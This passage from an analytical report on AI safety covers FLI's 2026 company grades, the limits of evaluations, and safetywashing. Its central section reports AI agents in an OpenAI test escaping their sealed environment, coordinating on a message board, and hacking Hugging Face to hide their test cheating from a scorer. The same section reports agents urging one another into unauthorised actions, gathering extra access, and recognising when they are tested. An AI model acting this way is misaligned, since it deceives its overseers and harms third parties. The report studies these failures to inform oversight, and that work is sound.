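| Google DeepMind | US and UK | C (2.01) | C+ | D | Yes |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | D- (0.88) | F | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | F | No |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F | No |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

Existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was the weakest domain. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on interpretability because "detection is not prevention". That objection counts against a field into which investors and academics have put a lot of money and effort, but detection still has value if a developer holds back a model after finding a problem.

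The three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe. The European company scored lowest, although Europe has the most extensive AI law of the three. The four highest-ranked companies belong to American groups, which no general federal safety law covers. One European company is too few to judge European policy by, but the grades are no evidence that strict domestic law makes developers careful.

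More money did not bring better grades either. FLI gave lower grades in 2026 to four of the eight companies it had also rated in winter 2025, and a higher grade only to Meta. Part of the decline may be due to two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use. But the reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel called this "moving the goalposts".

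### How far to trust the grades

FLI is an advocacy group as well as a grader. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said in the press release that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". FLI grades companies partly on whether they have endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and partly on whether they answered FLI's own survey, so a company with excellent tests could lose marks on both.

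Two indicators out of 37 cannot explain the whole ranking, but the survey probably affects it beyond its own indicator, because it also supplies evidence on whistleblowing and outside testing. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Either careful companies are more willing to answer, or answering improves a company's grade, and the published scores don't show which.

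Most of the evidence has the same problem. FLI relies on what companies disclose and acknowledges it can't verify their claims, so it has to assume official reports are truthful. A secretive company with good safeguards may therefore look worse than an open one with mediocre safeguards. FLI also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so an average of C could mean the reviewers agreed or were badly split.

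Mistral told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes models that anyone can download and change, so it can't monitor every user as OpenAI can. It could still publish a safety plan, but FLI found none.

The ranking is more reliable than the grades. Another panel would probably also put Anthropic well above Mistral, because the difference in their published work is so large. The choice between a C+ and an A for Anthropic depends on how much safety the graders think a developer owes the public, and FLI chose graders who mostly think it owes a great deal.

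### The Hugging Face breach

The reviewers also found that developers did too little to examine the risks of models they were already using internally. FLI published that criticism on 7 July 2026. The main part of the attack on Hugging Face began the next day, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

To test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, OpenAI ran AI agents in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, without all the safeguards of its public products. The agents found a way online and set up a shared message board. METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that used it, about 700 of which took part in an attack.

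The agents already knew how to produce the answers to the test. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could hide their cheating from it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the effort was pointless, because the company's scorer did not run the check the agents were trying to defeat. Some agents refused to join in.

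Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, described access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, with no sign of tampering with public models. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a concerned customer. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, although one of its teams had seen warning signs in late May.

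OpenAI already had software that might have stopped the attack by reading models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run the software on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that its normal product instructions and controls could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Both figures somewhat overstate how well the safeguards would have worked, because OpenAI tested them after studying the incident and had used what it learned to improve the monitoring software. If the figures are even roughly right, OpenAI's most serious mistake was not using safety work it had already paid for.

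OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood wrote a separate report that mostly covers 7 to 13 July. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to demand more details and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

### What OpenAI spent afterwards

OpenAI used 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips to investigate. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, cites three infrastructure experts who put the cost at $4–15 million, and considers $7 million a safe guess. The $7 million is about as much as OpenAI gave AISI's Alignment Project in February. OpenAI may have taken the computing from its existing research budget, in which case the investigation did not add to its total spending.

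OpenAI also promised much more computing power for monitoring, but gave no figure. In August it said it had paused some training for two weeks on models intended for release and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Because OpenAI is competing with other developers, the delay could easily cost it more than the investigation.

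In November OpenAI named four outside organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, which all concern whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they did not. The breach therefore seems to have drawn OpenAI's attention to the risk that the fewest customers pay to address. Policy also played a part, since OpenAI said the agreements supported its commitments under the September accord. Some researchers think the access falls short of what OpenAI promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes one who noted that no assessor can read the company's internal messages.

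Advocates of public spending have also cited the case. ARI's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* uses it to argue for funding "assurance science", which is research into when and why AI models take unwanted actions.

### Why one incident cannot measure an industry

A single breach doesn't show whether OpenAI's agents misbehave more often than a competitor's, because nobody outside the developers knows how many similar tests they ran without trouble. OpenAI also shared the top grade for risk assessment, and two reviewers credited it with the broadest range of tests. A company that runs more dangerous tests has more opportunities for an accident, even if it is more careful than its rivals.

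Incident counts also depend on how hard people look. Anthropic searched its records after the breach and found three cases in which its own models had done something similar. Without that search, its record would have looked clean. California's attorney general cited 80 incidents when the state sued OpenAI in November, but that is a plaintiff's count, and no other developer has faced the same scrutiny. A rising number of reports could mean that systems are becoming more dangerous or that monitoring is improving.

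Comparing companies would require a common definition of an incident, a duty to report incidents, and the number of tests each company ran. Bengio and colleagues say the lack of incident reporting is one reason it is hard to judge how well current practices reduce risk.

### What evaluations can and cannot predict

Evaluations can show that a model has a skill more easily than they can show that it lacks one. A model that breaks into a test network has the skill to do so, but if it fails, the testers may have given it too little time or the wrong tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. They add that red-teaming results can change with the choice of testers, their instructions and the number of attempts.

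Predicting behaviour is harder than measuring skill. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is "very difficult" to use results to conclude much about settings that researchers haven't tested. In the Hugging Face case, the same model could be 100 times more or less likely to attack depending on the instructions and controls around it. The difficulty of the task mattered too. OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of the problems in the test, and those problems made up 93% of the ones discussed on the message board. A test with only solvable problems might have revealed nothing unusual.

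Groups of agents are even less predictable. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that moving from one model to a system of many agents adds sources of variation. OpenAI found that one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then did so after another agent told it to. Testing the first agent alone would have made it look safer than it was.

Models are also increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they think nobody is watching. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators must work out how a model that recognises it is being watched would act elsewhere. A good result may then show only how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

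Evaluations have still answered some important questions. Mallen thinks there is "pretty strong evidence" that current systems do not cheat to pursue long-term goals beyond their immediate task. The breach largely fits his view, since the agents were trying to pass a test. But OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered information and access that might be useful to the group, so the limits of a task are not always clear. Researchers would also need to test Mallen's conclusion again on future systems.

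### Safetywashing and later tests

In 2024 researchers found that scores on many safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. A developer could therefore build a more capable model and advertise its higher safety scores as progress on safety, a practice that became known as safetywashing. Money spent on raising those scores would have bought little beyond the capability gains the developer was already going to make.

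Later tests show that safety can decline as capability rises. CAICT reported in November 2025 that a Chinese reasoning model's harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind the breach, so the model's score on a benchmark for that behaviour would have worsened as training continued.

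Some newer benchmarks try to measure conduct more directly. The Center for AI Safety benchmarks that FLI used, for example, include tests of ethical restraint and honesty under pressure. Even a well-designed benchmark loses its value if developers train on it. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that developers may be doing this when every model scores 95%.

Combining benchmarks with evidence about a company's practices makes safetywashing harder. FLI's reviewers thought Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results were better than expected, but gave the company a failing grade on risk assessment. One reviewer used the term "safety-washing" more broadly, for companies that market their products as safer than rivals' when they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

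### Tests that changed products and launches

Developers have also fixed faults found through safety work. In July 2025 the American testing centre, CAISI, examined ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), CAISI found two flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with a trick that misled the AI, creating an attack that worked about half the time.

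CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but found the flaws in the released version, so customers had already been exposed to them. The vulnerabilities AISI found in GPT-5.6 and in Anthropic's Mythos and Fable are better examples of faults caught before release.

Testing has also led to stronger safeguards, including the protections against biological misuse that developers added in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that getting harmful answers from models has become harder, although users sometimes still succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. This is progress against casual misuse, but a determined expert may keep trying.

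Worries about what models can do have also delayed launches. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, after a preview period that the White House had asked for. Two days later, agents in OpenAI's internal test broke into Hugging Face's servers, some of them running on a version of GPT-5.6. The break-in shows that delaying a public launch cannot prevent harm from a model that its developer is already running. It doesn't prove that the government's assessment failed, because the agents lacked the public version's safeguards.

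Anthropic's decision in April to give Mythos only to a few trusted organisations has a clearer benefit. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, for as little as $50 per attempt. The organisations with access had about two months to find and repair flaws before Anthropic offered the public a comparable model, with added safeguards, in June. Nobody has measured how many attacks the delay prevented.
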